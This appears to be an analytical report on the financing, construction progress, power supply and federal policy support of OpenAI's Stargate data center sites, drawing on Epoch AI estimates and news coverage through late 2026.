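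Oracle's financing plans have changed quickly before. In June it did not expect to issue any more debt in 2026, yet the November sale included debt. Even if the current plan holds, it settles only how Oracle will pay for construction, and Oracle still needs OpenAI to pay for the capacity afterward.

### SoftBank's borrowing

SoftBank's risk comes mostly from its shares in OpenAI. By the end of 2025 it had completed an investment that gave it roughly 11 percent of the company, and had sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion to help raise cash. In February 2026 it committed another $30 billion as part of the $110 billion round that OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). SoftBank expected this to bring its total investment to about $65 billion and its stake to about 13 percent.

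SoftBank has borrowed heavily to buy these shares. In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that it must repay or replace with longer-term financing. It also sought a loan secured by its OpenAI shares. According to Dong, SoftBank had to cut the planned amount from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders could not reliably value a company whose shares do not trade publicly.

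Borrowing against shares magnifies losses. If a borrower pledges $20 billion of shares for a $6 billion loan and the shares lose half their value, the debt stays at $6 billion while the amount by which the shares exceed it falls from $14 billion to $4 billion. Long before the shares fell that far, the lender would normally demand more collateral or early repayment. SoftBank might then have to sell other assets at a time when investors were avoiding AI companies in general.

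SoftBank is also OpenAI's landlord in Milam County, so if OpenAI needed less compute, SoftBank could lose money on both its OpenAI shares and the rent.

### Loans for the other sites

Other Stargate sites use roughly the same structure as Abilene, with larger loans. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that banks led by JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were preparing $38 billion in debt for two campuses that the developer Vantage is building in Shackelford County, Texas, and in Wisconsin. Oracle is the tenant at both. Another group of banks lent $18 billion for a site in New Mexico called Project Jupiter.

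Banks rarely keep all of a loan this large. They sell pieces to other banks, to insurers and to private credit funds, which lend money they have collected from investors. The price of those pieces is a rough guide to how risky lenders think the loan is. In November 2026 Dubitsky cited reports that the New Mexico loan had traded at around 90 cents on the dollar. If the entire loan were sold at that price, the sellers would lose $1.8 billion, even though the borrower had not missed a payment. A bank that cannot sell its old loans without a loss has less capacity to make new ones.

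The sites have different developers and separate loans, so a construction failure in New Mexico would not directly harm the lenders in Texas. OpenAI's failure would harm lenders at both sites, because they depend on the same tenant, which depends on OpenAI as its customer. Investing in several Stargate sites therefore protects against problems at any one site but does little to protect against the larger risk that OpenAI fails.

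### The chip makers' deals

Nvidia announced a letter of intent with OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. A letter of intent is usually not binding. In December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the companies had still not signed a definitive agreement.

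Nvidia and OpenAI settled on a smaller, simpler deal than they had first planned. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 round in return for shares, and OpenAI secured new Nvidia capacity for inference. Nvidia has also promised to support certain lease and power payments at a campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults.

In OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, the buyer receives shares in the supplier. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it warrants, or rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights in stages that depend on how many chips it deploys and on AMD's share price. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, since each of them would own a smaller part of the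 company. If OpenAI deploys fewer chips, AMD loses sales but also gives away fewer shares.

Broadcom's arrangement with OpenAI is closer to an ordinary supply deal, since the companies announced no investment in either direction. In October 2025 they announced that they were developing chips to OpenAI's design, for 10 GW of capacity by the end of 2029. They had already been working on the chips together for about 18 months. Broadcom still takes a particular risk, because it could hardly sell chips designed for OpenAI's models to anyone else.

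### Circular financing

Critics describe deals like Nvidia's as circular financing, because a supplier gives money to a customer that spends it on the supplier's products. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia buys $10 billion of new OpenAI shares. OpenAI uses the $10 billion to pay Oracle for computing time, and Oracle spends $7 billion of that on Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia $2 billion to make.

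Nvidia now reports $7 billion in sales and $5 billion in profit on the chips. It also holds OpenAI shares that it values at $10 billion. Yet its cash has fallen by $5 billion, because it paid $10 billion for the shares and $2 billion to make the chips, and received $7 billion. If the shares keep their value, Nvidia has in effect accepted shares in a successful customer as payment for chips. If they become worthless, the $5 billion profit turns into a $5 billion loss, and investors who took the $7 billion in sales as a sign of independent demand have overestimated the market.

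Fortune (2026) applied this criticism to Nvidia in August, writing that the company was increasingly helping to finance infrastructure that creates demand for its own chips. Jurrien Timmer, an economist at the fund manager Fidelity, made a related point in October, warning that "the bubble might not be in valuations but in (circular) earnings" (quoted in Prior). A high share price can look reasonable when profits are high, but those profits may depend on the seller's own money.

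Companies that sell compute to OpenAI supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion in its February funding round, which supports the critics' argument. Nvidia invested $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion, and the same announcement included a new partnership with Amazon and new capacity from Nvidia.

The companies reply that the demand is real and that the investments only support it. OpenAI's Sarah Friar told CNBC in September 2025 that Nvidia's equity would start the build-out and that Nvidia would be paid for its chips as they were deployed. Nvidia has said it does not require the companies it invests in to use its technology. That statement was hard to reconcile with the letter of intent, which tied each payment to another gigawatt of Nvidia systems, but it fits the later $30 billion investment somewhat better.

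Suppliers have long financed their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to buyers. The important measure is how much of the customer's spending money comes from sources other than its suppliers. OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue in 2025 was outside money, and it covered less than 40 percent of the company's spending. The rest had to come from investors, and the February round showed that many of the largest investors are also suppliers.

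### OpenAI's commitments and its income

OpenAI's total for future compute has changed several times. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation reportedly raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In September the industry newsletter *AI* used a total of $750 billion (Parekh, 2026).

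These numbers measure different things. A spending target includes purchases that OpenAI has not yet contracted and could drop, while a commitment may include options and letters of intent. Only part of each total is debt that a supplier could enforce in court, and OpenAI has not published the contracts that would show how much. OpenAI has already got out of plans at Abilene and with Nvidia before they became contracts.

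OpenAI's revenue is far smaller than any of these totals. The $856 billion is about 66 times its 2025 revenue. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI said revenue had grown to $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The company still expects to need a great deal of outside money. In its July presentation, it projected that it would spend $278 billion more in cash than it took in, a smaller shortfall than it had forecast earlier.

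Investors have begun to bargain harder. In November 2026, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). A few days before the deal, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described the company as falling short in its attempts to raise money. "Stall" is too strong, since OpenAI's valuation had risen by roughly half from about $840 billion after the February round. But $11 billion is a tenth of what OpenAI announced in February, and it would cover only about two months of the $60 billion a year that the Oracle contract implies.

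OpenAI could also sell shares to the public. In June the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was preparing to do so at a valuation of $1 trillion. Dong wrote in July that the company had reportedly postponed the sale until 2027. Until then, OpenAI has no public share price, so SoftBank's lenders have to estimate what the company is worth while private investors set its valuation.

### Lenders and the pace of building

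Private parties bear any losses at every stage of the financing. Some of them are outside the AI industry, since Blue Owl invests for insurance companies and individuals as well as large institutions. A federal loan guarantee, the subject of a public dispute in November 2025, would have moved part of the risk to taxpayers.

Because lenders can lose money, they can also slow construction or change its form. OpenAI leases data centers instead of owning them because lenders doubt its credit. Timmer made a similar point about Oracle before its October investor day, writing that "the bond market is regulating as it always does". Oracle then capped its fundraising and forecast that its capital spending would peak before fiscal 2029.

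So far, when one lender has refused, builders have mostly found another. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, which had helped finance Abilene, would not back a $10 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. Oracle said that the developer had chosen a different partner and that the project was on schedule. Finding a replacement gets harder as the sums grow, because relatively few institutions can lend $10 billion or more to a single site, and many of them have already lent against Oracle's rent at other sites.

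## What has been built and how the sites get power

In late November 2026, Abilene was the only American Stargate site with working chips. Construction had begun at six others, and OpenAI was planning another in Georgia. The companies' statements can make a site sound further along than it is. In September 2025, a fact sheet from Oracle (2025) described the Abilene campus as "already up and running" when only one of its eight buildings was reaching full operation.

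### Measuring a data center from outside

Much of the independent evidence on these sites comes from Epoch AI. According to its *Methodology*, researchers learn of a site from news reports, announcements or databases, then use satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate its power, compute and cost.

Cooling equipment is an especially useful clue. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the chillers around a building indicate how much computing equipment it can hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that chillers are hard to hide. If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they get a more reliable estimate by multiplying that number by the power each chip's server draws. They usually multiply IT power by 1.4 to get total power, or by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon.

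About four in five of these IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the true value is probably between roughly 700 and 1,400 MW. The estimates are of the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that because of idle time and maintenance.

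In its April 2026 survey of the seven American sites, Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW of total power by 2029. It first put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, then halved that figure six days later. Epoch AI had originally counted four buildings as operational because Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a satellite image from March 24. At 103 MW of IT power each, the four buildings come to 412 MW, or about 0.6 GW with cooling and other overhead.

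On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches two buildings and about 0.3 GW of total power. Epoch AI corrected the survey the next day and moved its completion date for the campus from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. The estimate of the buildings' size had been right, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are working. Fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, which was one hint that the chips there might not be running yet.

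Both April figures are now out of date. On September 10, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of capacity. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI trained its recently released GPT-6 Astra at Abilene.

Epoch AI has counted all eight buildings as operational since November 1, for a total of 824 MW, but it had no direct confirmation for the last two. It reasoned that Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 then took seven more months to start operating. But Epoch's corrected timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after the September image, which would put Building 8's start in late November.

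Oracle's *AI Data Centers*, a web page with announcements up to October 23, still lists 75 percent of capacity as delivered. Epoch AI's dates for Abilene have also been slightly early before. In June, Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the capacity, according to The Next Web, but Epoch AI's timeline showed half of it running since late May. Confirmed capacity is therefore 618 MW, and 824 MW is a reasonable estimate for the end of the year.

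### The sites one by one

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power for the seven sites in its survey, along with OpenAI's own figure for Georgia.

| Site | Builder | Owner of the chips | Planned IT power | Operating IT power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 824 MW | 618 MW confirmed, 824 MW estimated | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 MW | 0 | August 2027 to November 2028 |
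| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 857 MW | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 1,750 MW | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | 214 MW | 0 | March 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 988 MW | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 902 MW | 0 | End of 2028 |
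| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | Not settled | 3,200 MW (total power) | 0 | In phases, 2028 to 2032 |

The seven surveyed sites add up to about 6.9 GW of IT power, or nearly 10 GW in total. Abilene makes up 12 percent of that if all its buildings are running.

The Shackelford County site has the most detailed schedule. Vantage has filed a construction completion date with the state for each of the ten buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to each for installing and testing equipment. That puts the first building in service in August 2027. The extra time seems sensible, since Building 4 at Abilene missed its filed date by about two months.

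Three of the end-of-2028 dates are cautious estimates. Builders began clearing land in Milam County in September 2025, and comparable projects have typically reached a gigawatt two to two and a half years after that stage. That would put completion around the start of 2028, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* uses the end of the year because delays are more common than early finishes. In New Mexico, a stormwater permit gives a completion date of the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year. In Michigan, the local utility is to supply full power by December 2027, but that deadline can slip by a year, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* assumes it will.

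The end-of-2028 date for Port Washington comes from an environmental analysis. In late July, two of the four buildings had about half their roofs in place, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

The contractor Walbridge broke ground on the $16 billion campus in Saline Township in June 2026 (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). Satellite images had shown crews clearing the land six months earlier. Oracle has since reported that the first building is fully enclosed and that all 18 transmission towers are up.

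The Lordstown site is mainly a factory. SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn are converting a former General Motors plant there to make servers and other data center equipment. Nobody has published a capacity for the data center beside it, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* estimates it from other announcements. OpenAI had given 1.5 GW for Lordstown and Milam County together, and SB Energy later announced 1.2 GW for Milam County, which leaves 300 MW for Lordstown, or 214 MW of IT power. Most of the roof was on by the end of July.

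OpenAI announced its Georgia project, Project Camellia, in July 2026. Instead of leasing the campus from a developer as it does elsewhere, OpenAI would design and develop it itself. It is contracting with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, but OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) acknowledges that much work remains on design, financing and the operating model.

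w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) cites a county valuation of $20 billion, while The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre* uses the higher figure in its title. Even $30 billion works out at only about $9 billion per gigawatt, which is far too little to include the chips.

### Why gigawatts are not compute

Two sites with the same power supply can have very different amounts of compute if they use different chips. When Abilene had four working buildings, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 509,000 H100-equivalents on 412 MW of IT power. It now estimates 1,019,000 on 824 MW. Both estimates work out to about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as expected for buildings with similar chips.

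Epoch AI projects that the Milam County site will have 2,496,000 H100-equivalents on 857 MW of power, or about 2,910 per megawatt. The site would have almost two and a half times as much compute as Abilene with only 4 percent more power.

The Milam figure is a forecast, last updated in July 2026, for a site that has no chips yet. Epoch AI lists its hardware as unknown and assumes that chips will keep improving at the recent rate. Even within the Shackelford County campus, Epoch AI expects computing power per megawatt to rise from 2,200 H100-equivalents in the first building, due in August 2027, to almost 3,000 in the last, due 15 months later.

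Working sites also differ in how much compute they have per megawatt. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures from late November. Abilene has a fifth less power but 25 percent more compute. Amazon uses its own chips at many of its sites, while Oracle bought Nvidia's. H100-equivalents compare only the chips' rated speeds, so the gap in useful work could be smaller or larger.

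Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion and of Milam County at $32.5 billion. Both come to $37.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the other five sites come to almost exactly the same. Epoch AI has evidently applied one standard rate to all seven, so its estimates can't be used to tell whether SoftBank builds more cheaply than Oracle.

Industry executives have given a higher figure of around $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025). Counting total power instead of IT power would widen the difference, because Abilene would then cost about $26 billion per gigawatt.

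If the cost per gigawatt stays level while chips improve, the cost of an H100-equivalent would fall from about $30,600 at Abilene to about $13,000 in Milam County. Abilene has 12 percent of the IT power planned for the seven sites but less than 6 percent of the planned compute, so most of the compute that OpenAI expects from Stargate depends on chips that builders have yet to install.

### Power plants on site

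A new data center normally gets its electricity from the local utility, which has to check whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load and often has to build more. Requests from data centers grew enormously between 2022 and 2024. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection rose from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power projects.

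OpenAI's partners decided to generate much of their own power behind the meter, on the customer's side of the utility connection. In June 2026, Cleanview counted 6.8 GW of such plants across the Stargate sites, more than any other AI company and its partners were building.

By the time Trump told the companies at the White House that they could build power plants beside their data centers, Crusoe had been preparing to do so for months. Five months before the event, it had applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene, and the state had approved the permit in six days. Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025.

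These are aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines. Large power stations normally use combined-cycle turbines, which get more electricity from the gas by using the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. Crusoe chose the aeroderivative turbines because the wait for combined-cycle turbines had reached as much as seven years.

The Shackelford County campus will get its power from gas-fired piston engines. On November 19, 2026, Texas gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 of them, with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. The new capacity exceeds the roughly 2 GW that Epoch AI expects the campus to draw, presumably because a site that runs on its own engines needs spares.

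The permit came the same week that Texas resumed approving gas plants for data centers after a two-month halt. It also came before Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on pausing all data center permits, takes office as governor on January 19, 2027. Hinojosa said after the election that she could not stop projects that already had permits.

Getting power has been much harder in New Mexico. In March 2026, the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to the Doña Ana County site. In April, Oracle and its partners replaced the planned gas turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. The fuel cells still need gas, but they pollute less than turbines because they turn it into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

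ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian trade report, cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that gas supply problems could delay the site by a year or two. Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026) reports that Oracle sent the developer this notice in September over energy delays, a claim that events beyond its control may excuse it from an obligation. Oracle has stood by the planned start date, according to a Financial Times report summarized by the Korean news site iNews24. In mid-October it revised the fuel cell design again in response to comments from the public and the state's environment department.

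Connecting to the grid also carries risks. The Michigan site will get all its electricity from the utility DTE Energy, with battery storage that the project pays for. At Port Washington, Vantage is putting up buildings before the state has approved the power lines for them. The site could therefore miss its planned start in the second half of 2027, according to an analysis by the research firm Aterio reported in ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

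State agencies made most of these decisions. The president can endorse a campus in New Mexico, but that does not bind the state official who decides whether a pipeline may cross state land.

### Slower and more expensive than rivals

On-site power was supposed to save time, and at first it did. Crusoe says it had the first two buildings at Abilene running 12 months after crews began putting them up, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. Epoch AI dates full operation of the second building to late December 2025, three months after Crusoe's date.

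Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that faults in the site's power and cooling equipment took it offline for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June.

Amazon began building the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic at about the same time as Crusoe began Abilene, and powered it from the grid. The campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Cleanview concludes that the first gigawatt data center ran on grid power rather than jet engines.

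The comparison is fair on timing, but it rests largely on one rival site, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Amazon had far more experience building data centers than Crusoe. It also measures power rather than compute, and by November Abilene had overtaken New Carlisle in Epoch AI's estimate of compute. A fast grid connection like the one in Indiana would not have been available to a developer waiting in the queue in Northern Virginia.

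Cleanview compares the cost of Abilene with that of a typical powered shell, a data center building with its electrical equipment but without the chips. A shell usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told students at Stanford that his company's shell cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants.

Different units may explain part of this gap. Crusoe's $15 billion for the whole Abilene project is $12.5 billion per gigawatt of total power but about $18 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If Lochmiller meant IT power and the usual range refers to total power, Abilene was only somewhat more expensive than normal. In either case, the chips cost more than the buildings and the power plant together. It can make sense for a lab short of compute to pay several billion dollars extra to start a year sooner, as long as the plant works.

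### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced a potential 600 MW expansion near the Abilene campus. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, an increase of 900 MW. The 600 MW figure may refer to IT power alone.

In March 2026, OpenAI dropped the plan for a larger campus at Abilene and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. If compute per megawatt rises as quickly as Epoch AI projects, OpenAI's preference for newer chips was a strong reason to withdraw. The winter outages may also have influenced the decision, though OpenAI did not cite them.

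Crusoe is developing the 900 MW for Microsoft instead. No government official is known to have had a say in the change, although Trump had presented Stargate as a national project.

### Local opposition

People who live near the sites worry mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. Lordstown has banned future data centers. Saline Township resisted the Michigan campus until the developer, Related Digital, sued, alleging that the township's zoning rules unlawfully excluded the project. The settlement allowed construction, according to TechRepublic's *Michigan Secures ‘The Largest Economic Project in History’ From OpenAI, Oracle*, but some residents are still fighting the project. Across the United States, at least 47 large data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, according to a count the Financial Times published in October.

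OpenAI has responded mainly with promises about money. In January 2026 it pledged that all Stargate campuses would "pay their own way" on energy, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). In Georgia it has offered $80 million in community benefits and an annual independent audit of its commitments. It has also considered renaming data centers "compute campuses", according to Hale's *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (2026).

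In the November 2026 elections, voters approved dozens of local measures against data centers. Two days later, OpenAI promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements to keep construction plans secret, to cut its power use when demand on the grid is high, and to publish a "local compact" for each site. It also asked lawmakers to make some of these practices compulsory for the whole industry (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

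The most valuable of the new promises may be the "financial assurances" to other electricity customers if OpenAI cancels or delays a project. Somebody has to pay for the power lines a utility builds for a 1 GW campus, even if the campus never opens, and OpenAI had already backed out of one expansion that year. Customers' protection will depend on the size of the assurances and who guarantees them.

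### The record against the promises

At the White House in January 2025, Son said the partners would immediately begin deploying $100 billion. A year later, two buildings at Abilene were working. Epoch AI estimates that those two cost $7.8 billion, including chips, and that the total for all eight buildings is $31.2 billion.

These sums leave out money spent on unfinished buildings, so actual spending is higher. Oracle's capital spending from June 2025 through August 2026 came to about $84 billion, but that was for all its customers. With what SoftBank and the developers have spent, the whole program may have passed $100 billion sometime in 2026. If so, reaching that total took well over a year, and most of the money came from companies acting under separate contracts, not from the venture Son was describing.

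In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) expected to secure its full commitment of $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of the year. How close it came depends on what counts as secured:

- Announced: about 8 GW, made up of the nearly 7 GW that OpenAI listed in September and the Michigan campus that followed in October.
- Contracted: about 7.5 GW.
- Under construction: six sites with a planned total of about 8.3 GW, though at most of them crews had only begun to clear land. This exceeds the contracted figure probably because Epoch AI counts total power and companies often count IT power.
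- Operating: about 0.3 GW.

OpenAI therefore missed its own target for contracts by about a quarter. The announced total has since risen to about 11 GW, including Georgia but not the campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI plans to lease from SB Energy.

Epoch AI thinks there is enough time to finish the seven sites by 2029, because the builders are working on all of them at once. About 6.1 GW of IT power remains to be finished outside Abilene, and completing it by the end of 2028 would take about 2.8 GW a year. That is about four times the 0.7 GW or so that Stargate's American sites added in the 12 months to November 2026, all of it at Abilene.

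## What the federal government has contributed

At the January 2025 announcement, Trump promised the Stargate companies help with electricity and permits. His administration has since issued orders, offered federal land and exempted data centers from a tariff. The terms have nearly always been open to any company with a large enough project. OpenAI has asked for a tax credit and briefly seemed to ask for a loan guarantee, but there is no public sign that it has received either.

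### Emergency powers over energy

Trump spoke of emergency declarations at the White House event, and he had signed the main one the evening before. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) declared a national energy emergency and directed agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they have to speed up energy projects. For example, they can shorten Army Corps of Engineers reviews of projects that affect wetlands and streams, and consultations about endangered species. An agency must send the president a recommendation before it takes private land or uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the president steer production for national defense.

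The order cites the power needs of "the next generation of technology" but doesn't name any company or mention data centers. E&E News' *Trump 'energy emergency' centers on tech boom, national defense* treated the technology industry's demand for power as one of the order's two main justifications. The order's definition of energy includes gas, coal, oil, uranium and hydropower but leaves out wind and solar. This definition suits Stargate because most of its on-site power plants run on gas.

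S&P Global's *Trump's energy emergency declaration has limited immediate impact* (2025) reported that the order contained few specific policies and that the president's power to waive particular requirements was in question. Crusoe already had its Texas permit for the gas plant at Abilene by then, and no Stargate site is known to have used the emergency powers since. The powers would have helped little in New Mexico, where a state agency blocked the gas pipeline, because the order speeds up only federal decisions.

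### The July 2025 permitting order

Trump's main order on data centers came six months later, on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers any AI data center that needs more than 100 MW of new power. A smaller project can qualify if its sponsor has committed $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Factories and power projects that supply data centers can also qualify. All the Stargate sites exceed the 100 MW threshold, but so does Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, by a factor of ten.

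The order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its rules on air, water and contaminated land to speed up permits. It also allows a federal council to publish a schedule for each project's reviews. The Army Corps must consider whether data centers need their own general permit, which could replace some case-by-case approvals.

Federal law requires an environmental study before a major federal action. Under another provision of the order, agencies presume that financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to require a study. A developer could therefore borrow 49 percent of a data center's cost from the government without the loan itself triggering a study.

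The order also directs the Commerce Secretary to launch a program of financial support for these projects. The support could include grants, tax incentives, loans, loan guarantees and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy some of what a project produces. The order provides no money, and any spending depends on appropriations from Congress. Still, Trump had listed loan guarantees for data centers as an option less than four months before his officials ruled out a backstop for AI companies.

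No Stargate site is known to have received money from the program or a place on the council's schedule. State agencies and utilities have made the important decisions for most of the sites. Air permits are a partial exception, because states issue many of them under federal rules. Looser federal rules could benefit gas plants at Stargate sites and elsewhere.

### Federal land, with and without conditions

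The July order also revoked *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which President Biden had signed a week before the Stargate announcement. Biden's order told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites they could lease to companies for data centers capable of training the most advanced models. Companies would compete for the leases, and the winners would aim to start building by the beginning of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. They would own their data centers but pay all the costs, including market rent, and would have to obtain enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour.

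The leases would also have required companies to work with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, on testing the models they developed or ran at the site. Companies would have had to report their investors and limit the role of any that officials considered a security risk, which could have mattered to a venture with MGX as a shareholder. They would also have had to offer the government access to their models for national security work, and to plan how startups could rent computing capacity that the companies weren't using for frontier training.

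Officials choosing among applicants had to consult the attorney general about competition and consider whether an applicant already had a federal site. They also had to pick at least one group of smaller companies if a suitable one applied. The government was helping private projects, but also directing them to some extent. A lab would still have decided which models to train, but it would have given up some control over who tested them and who could use its spare capacity.

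Trump said at the Stargate event that he wouldn't rescind Biden's order. When he later did, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the order's climate and diversity requirements. The replacement order still offers federal land but drops the clean power rule, the model testing and the provisions on competition among AI companies. It requires competitive leasing only on military land. For other federal sites, the Interior and Energy departments are to consult the Commerce Department on which companies should get them.

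The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. The day after Trump signed the July order, it announced that it had chosen four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). The department offers land, and at some sites power lines and water, but no construction money. Its call for proposals at Oak Ridge, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, specified that applicants alone would fund any lease.

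Two of the four sites had developers by the summer of 2026. On July 20, the NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center at Savannah River. Amentum still needs a final agreement and further federal approvals.

Nine days later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gave the Paducah site to the investment firm Brookfield, with the energy company NextEra building the power supply. The two companies plan a 1.8 GW campus, funded with over $100 billion in private money, and expect to finish it in 2031. Neither announcement names an AI lab as a tenant, so OpenAI or any of its competitors could still rent space at either site.

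The one Stargate campus planned for federal land is in Pike County, Ohio, on a former Energy Department site that was not among the four.

### The tariff exemption

In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, which allows import duties on national security grounds. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says it covers a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists an explicit exemption for chips used in American data centers.

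The tariff exemption is probably the most valuable federal measure for Stargate. Stargate has almost certainly used it, because Oracle was still bringing new buildings into service at Abilene months after the tariff took effect. A 25 percent duty on an order the size of Oracle's $40 billion purchase for Abilene would be $10 billion, more than the banks lent for the buildings. But the exemption only spares Oracle a cost that the same proclamation would otherwise have imposed, and it applies to every data center in the country. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that computers worth $143.2 billion entered the United States in the first half of 2026, and that importers paid the tariff on hardly any of them.

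The exemption may not last. A government review that could end it was due on July 1, but the administration had still not published it in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has said he wants a broad chip tariff that exempts companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Such exemptions would give officials more room to favor particular companies than the current one, which depends only on where the chips will be used.

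CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimated in October that applying chip and server tariffs to data centers would cost about $180 billion a year. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in a high number. Doubling Hsiao's six-month import count and applying a 25 percent duty gives only about $72 billion a year, so the estimate must assume higher rates, a wider range of products or rapid growth in imports. Even $72 billion would seriously burden companies that already have trouble raising money.

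### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

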